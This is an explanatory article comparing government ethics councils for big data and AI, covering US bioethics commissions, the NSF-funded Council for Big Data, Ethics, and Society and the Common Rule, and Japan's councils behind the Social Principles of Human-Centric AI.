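# Government ethics councils for big data and AI, and how their principles compare

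## What government ethics councils and statements of AI principles are

A government ethics council is a group that a government appoints or funds to advise it on the ethics of some field. Since 2014, governments in several parts of the world have created such councils for big data and artificial intelligence (AI), under names that include commission, committee, advisory board, expert group and centre. Many of these councils have written a statement of principles, a document, often only a few pages long, that lists general values or duties for developing and using AI. Transparency, fairness and accountability appear in a great many of these statements, but it is much less clear whether the governments that published them want the same things.

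"Big data" has no settled definition, but people generally mean collections of data too large, varied or fast-growing for older methods of storage and analysis. Much of the ethical trouble comes from combining records, because details that someone gave to a shop or a hospital can reveal something different once an analyst joins them to other files. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as the theory and development of computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. An AI system is one such computer system. (The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, has a more technical official definition.) "Algorithmic system" is a wider term for any automated procedure that makes or supports decisions, with or without AI. A housing office that ranks applicants by adding up points in a spreadsheet runs an algorithmic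 system that doesn't use AI. If the office trains a model on past tenants' records to predict who will fall behind on rent, it also runs an AI system. A principle that covers only AI would not protect an applicant whom the spreadsheet wrongly ranks last.

### The older model: bioethics commissions

Government ethics councils for data and AI follow a model from medicine. In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by creating an eleven-member National Commission on research with human subjects (Capron 2017, *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*). Its best-known work, the *Belmont Report* of 1978, sets out ethical principles for such research. Federal regulators turned the commission's advice into rules requiring an independent board to review each study and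 participants to give informed consent (Brian and Cook-Deegan 2017, *What's the Use?*). France set up a permanent national committee in 1983, and other countries followed. In 2018, Köhler, Reis and Saxena wrote to every such committee they could identify, using 146 addresses, and 87 committees answered (2020, *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*). Most still concentrate on medicine. Koporc et al. (2026) surveyed 26 councils in 23 EU countries and found that 19 worked on bioethics and research ethics, while fewer covered data or AI. France, Denmark and Germany have each set up a separate body for data or digital ethics.

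### Why governments appoint them

Governments set up ethics councils partly because some decisions mix technical detail with a conflict of values, and officials want help with both. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, adds that a commission can substitute for action when politicians need to do something but cannot agree on what. Capron, who was staff director of the American bioethics commission that sat from 1980 to 1983, calls a commission in this role a "dumping ground". He thinks the greatest service a commission can do is to act as a "crucible", working out conclusions on a question that still divides people.

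A council's results can differ from the government's motives for consulting it. In 1980 three large religious organisations pressed President Carter about the dangers of human genetic engineering, and the White House passed the matter to Capron's commission. The resulting report, *Splicing Life*, shaped federal oversight of gene therapy. In 1994 a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, recommended that scientists be free to create human embryos for some research. President Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours but adopted many of the others. Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that the panel was still useful to Clinton, who could position himself to its right. A council may therefore serve a government's needs even when its main recommendation is rejected, so whether the government took the advice is an incomplete test of success.

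For data and AI, governments have added an economic motive. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), a response to a public consultation on a new advisory body of that name, says ministers thought existing law was a sound foundation, but government needed a lasting ability to identify where clearer guidelines or regulation were necessary. They also thought stronger ethical guidelines would give businesses the confidence to innovate. Some companies that responded thought the plan focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that the Centre could not challenge unethical practice while keeping close links to industry.

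### How the councils differ

Some councils are temporary commissions, which are given a fixed question and an end date and dissolve once they have reported. Others are standing councils, which have no planned end and advise as questions arise. Whether a council is temporary or standing depends partly on politics. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that the National Commission was originally proposed as a permanent body. Congress gave it two years and later added a third. Capron wants commissions to be open-ended, because once a commission has closed nobody is left to press for action on its report. He points to the French committee, which had issued more than 120 reports by 2017 under successive presidents. Köhler and colleagues also lean towards standing bodies. They consider it reasonable to assume that such bodies are more consistent, but they have not measured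 this.

A disadvantage of permanence is that a long-lived body has to replace its members, as Gray's comparison of the two early American commissions shows fairly well. The National Commission kept its original members throughout, apart from two who died, and they learned to find common ground despite deep disagreement over abortion. The commission that followed had rotating terms, and 21 people served in its eleven seats. Late in its life, eight members were replaced at once, partly because of a change of president.

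Councils also differ in who chooses their members. The president of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, appoints the members of the German Ethics Council, a standing body with its own statute. In Britain, a government minister appointed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021). Under the New Zealand government's *Data Ethics Group terms of reference*, a senior official picks nine people for terms of two or three years. Governments appoint the members of 61 of the 87 committees that Köhler and colleagues surveyed. Only 35 committees had no concerns about their independence, but the survey cannot show that government appointment causes such concerns.

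Legal protection only partly secures a council's independence. In 21 of the 26 councils that Koporc et al. studied, no outside body can revise an opinion, but a government that picks a council's members has already influenced its opinions. Control of the staff also matters. The National Commission's members asked their first executive director, an NIH official, to resign because they had to examine research that NIH funded.

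Membership rules can also limit how many seats go to interested parties. In bioethics these were researchers, and Congress allowed no more than five of the National Commission's eleven members to be people engaged in research on human subjects. One critic, George Annas, expected the five to dominate. In Capron's account they did not, although the commission did endorse leaving the oversight of research to boards on which researchers usually hold a majority. For AI the interested parties are mostly the companies that build and sell the systems. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the chapter of the United States Code that governs most American advisory bodies, sets a loose standard of membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Counting company employees would also miss professors who have industry funding. Koporc et al. asked EU councils about members who represent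 other organisations' interests. Of the 25 that answered, 11 had no restriction or reporting duty for such members, beyond any rules on political office.

What happens after a council reports depends first on whether the government must reply. The strictest requirement comes from the 1978 statute for Capron's commission, preserved in the United States Code (2008). It gave an agency 60 days to publish a recommendation it received and invite comments. The agency then had 180 days to decide, and had to either act or publish its reasons for refusing. Under the looser general American rule, the president has a year after a presidential advisory committee makes a public report to send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Inside Global Tech's *The UK Government's Response to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) reports that British ministers gave themselves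 six months to answer the Centre's substantive recommendations.

A government can satisfy any of these duties by rejecting the recommendations. It can also respond late, and Capron concedes that his own commission's power was "less than it seemed", because only an annoyed Congress could have enforced it. Koporc et al. report that many European councils have no means of checking whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

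An ethics council's advice becomes binding only when someone with legal power adopts it. Under American law, advisory committees can only advise officials, who make the decisions. Every US state passed a statute modelled on one commission's report, *Defining Death*, but the same commission's report on compensating injured research subjects restated what experts already agreed on and changed nothing. *A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz, 2017) links such failures to the "arms-length" design of these bodies, in which the government supplies money and questions and then stays out of the deliberations. This independence makes the advice more credible but also easy to ignore, and Schwartz finds that governments ignore it rather often.

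Most statements of AI principles are soft law, meaning rules that governments or organisations agree to follow but that no court enforces. An auditor, a journalist or another government can still hold a ministry to these rules, and a legislature can later copy them into a statute.

### The five parts of a principle

Principles tend to be general because committees write them. In the foreword to *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, a collection of essays on bioethics commissions, the editor observes that general, uncontroversial positions are the ones commission members can agree on, and that the finer points can wait for a particular case. The chair of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation faced the resulting problem of applying such principles. The chair told a committee of the UK Parliament that a lot of work had already gone into principles, and that the job now was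 to ask what they meant in practice.

A principle that can guide conduct has up to five parts, as this invented example from country A shows: "Transparency. A benefits office that uses an AI system to assess claims should, where feasible, tell claimants that it does so and which data the system uses. If the office fails to tell a claimant, an official must decide the claim afresh."

The **value named** is transparency. On its own the word instructs nobody to do anything.

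The **duty** is to tell claimants that a system is in use and what data it relies on. Other drafters could have derived different duties from the same value. Jobin and colleagues compared ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. Some call for disclosure of source code, and others for disclosure of a system's limitations, the evidence for using it or even the money invested in it. Many guidelines also use "transparency" to mean explainability, which is the ability to explain how a particular output came about in terms the affected person can follow. This is more demanding, and Country A's office does not owe it to claimants.

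The benefits office is the **bearer** of the duty, and the company that built the system owes the claimant nothing here. Guidelines vary widely on who is responsible. Jobin and colleagues found developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry" all named as responsible.

The **qualifying words** are "where feasible". The clause apparently lets the office itself judge what is feasible, so an office whose old software cannot print an extra line on a letter might excuse itself for years.

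The **remedy** is a new decision by an official. Without it, a claimant could complain that the office had broken the principle, but no one would have to act on the complaint.

### Agreement in wording and agreement in substance

Now suppose that country B has a principle of transparency as well.

| Part | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Value named | Transparency | Transparency |
| Duty | Tell claimants that a system is in use and what data it relies on | Publish a technical description of the system |
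| Bearer | The benefits office | The company that built the system |
| Qualifying words | "where feasible" | "subject to commercial confidentiality" |
| Remedy | An official decides the claim afresh | None |

In each country, a woman applies for housing benefit, and the office turns her down because the system confuses her with a stranger who has large debts. In country A, the office has told her that a system assessed her claim using credit records, so she has a fair chance of guessing what went wrong. If the office had not told her when it could have, she could have the claim decided again. In country B, the company has put a description of its product online, leaving out anything it regards as a trade secret, but nobody has told the woman that the product exists.

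Both governments name transparency as one of their AI principles, so their documents agree in wording. The documents do not agree in substance, because they do not require the same conduct in the same case.

Different headings can also cover the same duty. Country C might impose country A's duty, on the same office and with the same remedy, under the heading "accountability", and anyone who compared only headings would conclude that A and C differ. The practical difference between two duties can also depend on the case. If country A's office can show that notifying claimants is not feasible, its claimant ends up about as badly informed as the one in country B. If a document only names a value, its substance cannot match or conflict with that of any other document, because it does not specify what anyone must do.

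Agreement in wording is still useful, because a vague shared principle can lead to a precise one. The *Belmont Report* was also general, and American regulators developed review boards and consent rules from the commission's work. But shared wording is weak evidence that two governments would treat the same person alike. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines converged on a handful of principles but differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they cover, and how to carry them out. Two governments could disagree about why transparency matters and still send the claimant the same letter, but the other differences directly affect whether she gets a letter, who has to send it and what she can do if it never comes.

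## 2014–2016: the US council on the ethics of big data research

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research, supported an early data ethics council, the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, through a fixed-term research grant. From 2014 to 2016, the council's roughly twenty scholars worked on what researchers owe to the people in their data. They objected mainly to a federal rule that treats research as harmless if the data are already public.

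### How the Council began

The Council was planned slightly before the White House review of big data, with which it shared people and ideas. Experfy's *Council to Address Big Data Ethics* (2015) reproduces a White House announcement that the Council would launch in early 2014. The announcement came from a set of fact sheets that The Living Library's *White House Unveils Big Data Projects, Round Two* dates to 12 November 2013. President Obama ordered the review two months later, in a speech about reforming American signals intelligence, and gave his counselor John Podesta 90 days to complete it.

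Podesta's group helped organise three university conferences. The technology researcher danah boyd organised the one in New York with help from Geoffrey Bowker, Kate Crawford and Helen Nissenbaum. The four became the Council's directors. According to the conference's web page, Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014), the results would inform the "anticipated" council as well as the White House.

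The Executive Office of the President published the review in May as *Big Data* (2014). Podesta's group warned that combined data are hard to keep anonymous and that big data can produce unintended discrimination. They also doubted that asking people's permission when collecting their data still protected them. All three concerns reappear in the Council's work. But the review's six recommendations covered consumer privacy, data breaches, foreigners' privacy, pupils' data, the detection of discrimination, and access to email, not research ethics.

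The grant, number IIS-1413864, provided $299,840 to the Data & Society Research Institute, which boyd had founded in New York. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2014), the grant ran from April 2014 to September 2016 and was meant to help researchers avoid repeating known mistakes. The Council also had the narrower task of advising NSF on how to encourage ethical practice in big data research.

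Bowker was at the University of California, Irvine, Nissenbaum was at New York University, and boyd and Crawford both worked for Microsoft Research. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Members* page lists sixteen others, nearly all with university posts, including the computer scientists Edward Felten and Arvind Narayanan, the law professors Paul Ohm and Frank Pasquale, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the astronomer Alyssa Goodman. Microsoft therefore employed two of the four directors of a council whose subject included what companies do with their users' data, although the Council later recommended ethics review inside companies.

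### The rule on human subjects

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, sets out the review board and consent requirements that regulators developed from the National Commission's advice. As the Council explained in *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* (2015), the version then in force dated from 1981 and was last substantially revised in 1991. The rule applies only to federally funded research, but most institutions that regularly receive federal funding require all their researchers to submit proposals to an institutional review board (IRB).

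A project could avoid full review if it had no "human subject" or fell into an exempt category. Legally, a human subject was a living person about whom a researcher obtained either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. One exempt category covered existing data that were publicly available. *FAQs from Applicants*, an NIH guidance page, explains that this wording was for sources such as census data. Researchers with exempt projects still had to send the board an application describing the risks.

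In September 2015 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies proposed to go further and exclude some research from the Common Rule altogether, including studies of public datasets. The Congressional Research Service's *Updating the Common Rule in an Era of Big Health Data* (2016) describes part of the excluded work as "inherently low-risk" and already under independent controls. Nobody would have to assess the risk of an excluded study. The agencies had a decent reason for the proposal, since social scientists had complained for decades that boards designed for medicine gave an interview the same scrutiny as a medical experiment.

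Thirteen people from the Council replied in January 2016 with a *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*. They disagreed on whether the Common Rule should cover data science. Some wanted most non-medical data science excluded because the rule's assumptions about research fit it badly, and they wanted HHS to give that as its reason. Others preferred an exemption, because the application form could then at least include questions about linking datasets. All thirteen agreed that public data is not necessarily low-risk.

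### How two harmless datasets become revealing

The assumption that research on public data could do no further harm was once reasonable. If disclosure was the only possible harm, using data that was already public added none. The Council replied that researchers now combine datasets, so research on public data can cause new harm.

Suppose a transit agency publishes a month of journeys made with 40,000 fare cards, replacing each card number with a random code. The town also publishes the minutes of its planning hearings, which list the names of residents who spoke. Hardly anyone would object to either. Maria, a resident, spoke at three hearings that month and took the train home each time. In the half hour after each hearing, riders used 200 of the cards (1 in 200) to enter the station beside the town hall.

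An analyst who looks only at the first evening has 200 candidates for Maria's card. If people's evening journeys were independent of each other, about 40,000 × (1/200)³, or 0.005, other cards would match all three evenings by chance. Real journeys aren't independent, and a cleaner who works nearby would match every time, so the analyst might need a few more hearings. But eventually only one card is left, and it is also used every Tuesday and Friday at a station that serves an addiction clinic. By combining the minutes, which contain nothing about health, with the journey records, which contain no names, the analyst can learn Maria's name and probably her illness.

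Something similar happened in New York after a programmer obtained the city's supposedly anonymous taxi records through a freedom of information request. Analysts used the records to work out the likely religion of certain drivers, what celebrities had tipped, and who had probably been visiting strip clubs. The paper acknowledges that the city had anonymised the data poorly, so this case alone does not prove that careful anonymisation fails. The paper cites other research to support that claim.

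Consent doesn't solve the problem. Maria accepted the terms of her fare card, perhaps years earlier, when nobody could have told her about the hearings. Metcalf, Keller and boyd, in *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* (2016), the Council's white paper, point out that researchers ask for consent once, at the start, but new uses for the data keep emerging. The Council's 2015 report describes a genetics case in which researchers at Arizona State University took biological samples from members of the Havasupai tribe for work on diabetes, then used them without the members' consent to study schizophrenia and inbreeding.

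The Havasupai case also involved harm to a group, since a finding about inbreeding reflects on the whole tribe, including members who never gave a sample. In the fare-card example, the analyst might name nobody and publish only that most of the clinic's passengers come from one district. A landlord who then turned away applicants from that district would harm people who have never owned a fare card. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the law limits review boards to considering harms to individuals, so even if a board reviewed the study, it would have no authority to consider the harm to those applicants.

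The Council's main conclusion was that the established system of research ethics does not match the way big data produces knowledge. To fix this, it wanted regulators to look at what researchers will or could do with a dataset and what else they might combine it with.

The argument makes a strong case that harm can occur but offers little evidence of how often it does. The Council's letter concedes in a footnote that relatively little research had measured the risk to any individual, and the white paper lists this as an open question. HHS could fairly have answered that boards already tended to regulate social science according to its worst imaginable outcome. But the exclusion also rested on an untested belief about risk, and it would have removed the step where anyone checked.

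### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute of the period concerned an experiment by Adam Kramer of Facebook with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then both at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, they changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, hid some containing negative words from another, and hid posts at random from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but the paper caused an uproar in 2014 because the researchers had not asked users for permission and had instead treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent.

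People who thought the Facebook study was not research on human subjects, or not the kind that called for review, could say that internet companies constantly run A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions of a product. Metcalf and colleagues note that the main difference was that Facebook published its results. If publishing triggers ethics review, companies will learn to keep their results to themselves. In a statement reprinted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell argued more narrowly that no review was necessary because Facebook ran the study independently and Hancock had access only to results. The paper's editor, Susan Fiske, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably already existed when the authors applied to Cornell's board.

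The case on the other side seems stronger. The researchers tested a hypothesis about human emotion by intervening in people's lives, and reported the result as general knowledge in a scientific journal. Those people fit the Common Rule's definition of human subjects. The paper also credits all three authors with designing the research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the academics simply received an old dataset. The experiment stayed out of review because Facebook ran it. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

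The Council used the study to show that data science can be hard to classify as "research" or "not research", and did not decide which the study was. The letter to HHS also used the study to respond to the agencies' proposal to exempt some later uses of private data if people had received "prior notice". Experts could not agree on whether Facebook's notice was good enough, so the signatories asked for standards on the quality of notice. They also argued that a clause buried in a licence agreement should not count as meaningful protection.

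The study doesn't fit the Council's main finding well, though. It involved no public dataset and no linking of datasets, and even a better Common Rule would not have bound Facebook. In a separate essay, *Untangling research and practice*, boyd went further than the white paper and called for an approach to ethics that does not distinguish between corporate practice and research.

### What the Council recommended

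The white paper of May 2016 contains eleven recommendations.

| Area | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Make the Common Rule deal clearly with data science | Federal regulators |
| Policy | Try new kinds of ethics review that consider groups and hear from affected people | Policy makers and company leaders |
| Policy | Assess systems throughout their life, for example by auditing algorithms | Nobody named |
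| Policy | Bring data ethics into NSF's calls for proposals and grant decisions | NSF |
| Teaching | Produce case studies of real dilemmas | Funders, publishers and others |
| Teaching | Build ethics into data science courses | Funders |
| Teaching | Train librarians in data science | Nobody named |
| Teaching | Strengthen ethics work in professional associations | The associations |
| Networks | Create places where ethicists and engineers meet | Funders, universities, employers and associations |
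| Networks | Develop ethics review bodies for industry, inside and outside companies | Companies, by implication |
| Networks | Set standards for sharing company data with researchers | Nobody named |

The advice to NSF is the most usable because it is clear who should act and what they should do. The Council had looked at projects in NSF's big data programme and found ethics largely absent outside the "broader impacts" section that every proposal must contain. It suggested that applicants explain where their data came from, what the data might disclose, and what harm could follow from linking them to other datasets. Waller announced on the Council's website a poster presenting the recommendations at a meeting of the programme's investigators in Washington.

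The white paper is much more tentative about companies. It describes law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for "Consumer Subject Review Boards", which would give users some say over how a company uses their data. But the Council admits that voluntary review would be hard to enforce without some legal or other penalty.

### What the revised Common Rule did

The agencies published the final rule on 19 January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). It exempts research that uses identifiable private information if the information is publicly available, and the Social Security Administration's version still had this exemption in September 2026. The Council therefore did not prevail on its central point, and the exemption still depends on whether a dataset is public rather than on what a researcher plans to do with it.

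Research on public data ended up exempt rather than excluded, as some of the Council's signatories had preferred. They deserve little credit for this, because others had also attacked the proposal. The privacy group EPIC (2016) told HHS that the draft did not adequately account for modern privacy risks. *Proposed Common Rule Revisions Should Be Withdrawn* reports that a National Academies committee wanted the whole proposal withdrawn.

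A change in the definition of a human subject may matter more. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* shows that the definition now includes a person about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, where the old text used only "obtains". An analyst who works out from two public datasets that Maria attends a clinic has arguably generated such information. Her clinic visits are not themselves publicly available, so a review board could decide that the exemption does not apply. The analyst could reply that the study used only public data, and the wording of the exemption does not clearly settle the question. A separate branch of the exemption covers data recorded without identities and bars researchers from re-identifying anyone, but a researcher who relies on the public-data branch does not have to meet that condition.

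### Ten rules for researchers

Members and staff of the Council published their most practical text after the grant had ended. Zook, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Ten simple rules for responsible big data research*, tell researchers to:

1. Acknowledge that data are people and can do harm.
2. Recognise that privacy is more than a choice between public and private.
3. Guard against re-identification.
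4. Share data ethically.
5. Consider the strengths and limits of the data.
6. Debate the hard ethical choices.
7. Develop a code of conduct.
8. Design data and systems so that others can audit them.
9. Engage with the wider consequences of the work.
10. Know when to break these rules.

The last is for emergencies such as epidemics, and comes with a warning that the emergency must not be a convenient excuse.

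The first rule reverses the Common Rule's presumption. Under it, researchers should assume that any dataset, public or not, concerns people until someone shows otherwise. Zook and colleagues apply this even to ocean measurements, which can change the value of coastal houses.

The Council was giving advice on research ethics, and its white paper mentions AI only in passing. Its rules resemble a statement of principles and share some themes, such as privacy and auditing, with statements about AI, but they address scientists who collect, link or share data. They contain little guidance for a government office that buys an AI system to assess benefit claims and must explain a decision to a claimant or let her appeal. Later American committees took up those questions. The rules are soft law even for scientists. The third asks them to minimise the ways others could re-identify people in their published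 results "to the greatest extent possible", but provides no remedy for people who are identified anyway.

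## 2016–2026: Japan's advisory councils and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

In 2016, while the American council was finishing its advice on research data, Japan's government began asking experts how people should develop and use AI. The communications ministry and the Cabinet Office each set up a panel. A third council then wrote the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government adopted in 2019. The principles are not legally binding. The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in 2025 is only slightly stronger, because it relies on companies to cooperate and contains no penalties.

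### Three councils with overlapping members

Many of the experts came from a small circle. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) traces its origins to a scandal at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' professional association. The cover of the association's journal showed a robot maid depicted as a young woman holding a broom. After a public outcry, Arisa Ema, who studies the place of science in society, persuaded the association to set up an ethics committee. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism, and the association told its members that it had no immediate plans to check anyone's research against them. Several of the people involved later advised the government.

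Japan's Cabinet Office started its Advisory Board on AI and Human Society in May 2016 under Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's science council. The office's slides, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会* (2016), list twelve members, including lawyers, economists, AI researchers and the head of an AI company. The board was to examine how AI and society affect each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Harayama (2016) says the board looked at technology people could use in the near future rather than science fiction.

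The board worked from cases in transport, manufacturing, personal services and conversation. For each case, the members identified ethical, legal, economic, social, educational and research questions, then looked for those that recurred. One case was software that decides instantly whether to lend someone money. The members asked whether it is acceptable for AI to rank people by creditworthiness, whether the law should limit the data it uses, and whether applicants who withheld personal data would get worse ratings. They wanted people to be free to refuse AI, but also counted the benefits lost by not using it as a risk. Their web survey of the public drew only 110 responses. In its March 2017 report, the board left most of these issues for further study, though according to University Journal Online it did warn about services that manipulate users' emotions or beliefs without their knowledge.

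In October 2016 the communications ministry convened its own panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society. According to Tsuchiya (2018), its task was to assess the effects and risks of networked AI in each sector, contribute to international discussion of research guidelines, and study problems in the use of AI. One member told Wright that the phrase "AI network society" reflected a Japanese view of humans and AI as interdependent. Another interviewee explained the phrase differently, saying that three ministries were fighting over AI and the communications ministry could claim it by stressing networks. By Wright's count, about 95 per cent of the Conference's members were men.

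The first of the Conference's two documents, its draft research and development guidelines, which the ministry published in English in July 2017, contains nine principles: collaboration between systems, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, consideration for users, and accountability. The second, its guidelines on using AI, finalized in 2019, adds data quality, fairness and "proper utilization", which includes human intervention where appropriate. Only the research guidelines specifically mention human rights. An expert who helped draft the principles told Wright that some computer scientists thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The drafters kept the text abstract so that both sides could agree to it.

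The third body began in 2018 as a review council under the Cabinet Office, which re-established it in February 2019 as the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Its task was to propose principles that the government could build into its AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* lists 25 members. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo was chair, and Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratories, was vice-chair. Eleven members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan, and two of these eleven were also professors. The document lists no affiliations with trade unions or consumer organisations.

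The review council met eight times in 2018. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* uses the minutes to study how the text developed. Wright also read the minutes and found that members closely compared their wording with that of the European Commission's expert group. One member told Wright that the council had also debated a principle against military AI, in line with Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. The council dropped it because it would have made international agreement harder. The same member thought the finished text contained no specifically Japanese values.

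### Taking the drafts to the G7 and the OECD

In April 2016, before the Conference existed, Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, gave a one-page proposal from her ministry to the G7's information technology ministers at their meeting in Takamatsu, Japan. The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* lists eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The nine principles of 2017 are these eight plus collaboration. "Transparency" here means being able to explain and verify what a system does, which is closer to explainability.

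The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion, but the ministers did not adopt her principles. Their declaration, G7 (2016), mentions AI once, in a list of technologies whose development they would encourage while considering the wider effects on society. The ministry's summary, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), reports that the ministers "agreed" to aim to bring 1.5 billion more people online, but only that Japan "proposed" a discussion of AI principles.

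Japan kept pushing for international work on AI. When the G7 ministers met again in Italy in 2017, they credited the debate begun at Takamatsu in an annex to their declaration and gave the Japanese research guidelines as an example of the work that followed, though they again endorsed none of the individual principles. A month later the ministry and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris. The ministry had also lent staff to the OECD. *AI* (Porciuncula and Yokomori, 2017), a proposal for an OECD session at a United Nations internet forum, lists Yokomori as a ministry official on secondment. Years later an OECD official, Sheehan, told Japan Spotlight that the organisation's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan".

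That is good evidence that Japan helped put AI principles on the agenda, and the OECD official had less reason than the ministry to exaggerate. The evidence that Japan shaped the text is weaker. All three of Wright's interviewees believed their drafts had influenced the OECD's principles of May 2019, which the G20 used as its model a month later, but all three had sat on the committees. The Conference had also drawn its principles partly from lists by two US-based organisations, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Future of Life Institute. Any resemblance between the OECD's text and Japan's may therefore come from shared sources.

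### Society 5.0 and the seven principles

The *Social Principles* are based on the idea of "Society 5.0", from the government's science plan of January 2016. Society 5.0 is meant to follow the hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies. In it, computer networks and the physical world would work so closely together that the economy could grow while old social problems were solved. The government particularly has in mind Japan's ageing population, shortage of workers and emptying rural areas. Harayama's slides include a lesson from each earlier stage, such as sustainability from hunter-gatherers and efficiency from industry.

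The council named three values for this society:

- **Dignity:** people use AI as a tool to extend their abilities, without depending on it too much, and nobody uses it to control human behaviour in the pursuit of efficiency.
- **Diversity and inclusion:** people with different backgrounds and values can each pursue their own well-being.
- **Sustainability:** AI helps to reduce social disparities and deal with environmental problems such as climate change.

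To get there, Japan must become an "AI-Ready Society", with changes to people's skills, public services, industry, research and governance. The seven principles are mainly for legislatures and public authorities.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe human rights under the constitution or international standards. People decide how to use it, and those who develop, supply or use it share responsibility for the results. |
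| Education and literacy | Everyone gets equal access to education in AI, mathematics and data science, including working adults and the elderly. Developers should also study social science and ethics. |
| Privacy protection | AI that uses personal data must not infringe freedom, dignity or equality, even when the government runs it. People should have a substantial part in managing their data. |
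| Ensuring security | Society must study and manage the risks, and must not depend on one or a few types of AI. |
| Fair competition | Dominant countries and companies must not use their position to collect data unfairly. AI should not concentrate wealth and influence unfairly. |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI must not discriminate without justification. People should receive appropriate explanations and have chances for open dialogue about its use. |
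| Innovation | Universities, companies and countries should cooperate and share data and computing. The government must remove regulatory obstacles. |

Three of the principles, on education, fair competition and innovation, concern how a country organises itself, so a company could not satisfy them just by building a better AI system. The competition principle also covers states, and bars a country that dominates AI from infringing other countries' sovereignty. The education principle is meant to help people question an AI system's output, partly by teaching them about bias in data.

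The innovation principle is the oddest of the three, because it calls for the government to cut regulation in a text about ethics. The council could argue that a rule does harm if it keeps a useful driverless bus out of a village whose elderly residents cannot drive. But distinguishing such a rule from one that protects passengers is difficult, and the principle gives no test for doing so.

The transparency clause also has gaps. It calls for explanations of when AI is in use, where its data come from and how its results have been checked. A woman whose housing benefit claim failed because a system confused her with a debtor could use all of this information. But the explanations need only be "appropriate" and given "on a case-by-case basis", and the clause does not specify who must provide them or what she can do if she receives none. The council expected developers and businesses to write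 more detailed principles for themselves. Its members declined to define AI strictly and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general", which covers more than AI in the narrow sense but probably excludes a simple points-based spreadsheet.

Wright goes further, calling Japan's approach "ethics-washing" on a national scale, in which talk of a future without barriers distracts from present discrimination. He cites Ema's finding that women made up only 13.8 per cent of the people who created the *Social Principles*, although the text expresses hope of transcending gender. He also objects that an "AI-Ready Society" adapts people to the technology. That objection seems only half right, because the council defined the term as a society adapted to the use of AI but also wrote that humans must decide what AI is for. Wright also complains that the principles had no means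 of enforcement, which is harder to answer.

### From the principles to the 2025 law

The government adopted the principles in its AI strategy of June 2019. Ministries would remove obstacles for industry, and in return companies would follow the principles voluntarily. In a new version of the strategy two years later, the government promised to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits as ways to apply the principles. The Cabinet Office also revived the council, which had met three times by the time of a progress report from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

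PYMNTS's *Japan Tells Domestic Tech Sector to Prioritize 'Human-Centric' AI Growth* describes the next step, draft guidance for companies with ten principles. Under the draft, firms should respect individuals' dignity and not build AI to manipulate people's decisions wrongfully. The communications and economy ministries issued the final, voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024. The final version merged earlier guidelines, including the Conference's two documents, and kept education, fair competition and innovation as the last three of the ten principles.

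For a few months Japan seemed likely to go much further. A concept paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024 and a white paper in May both pointed towards more comprehensive regulation (Habuka, 2025). The Cabinet Office then set up a study group, which met seven times from July and interviewed 15 researchers, businesses and others. The Cabinet Office's summary of the group's report lists growing risks from AI but also the worry that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using it. In December The Japan Times (2024) reported that the group wanted a law under which the government could obtain developers' cooperation after a serious problem. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials to prepare a bill promptly.

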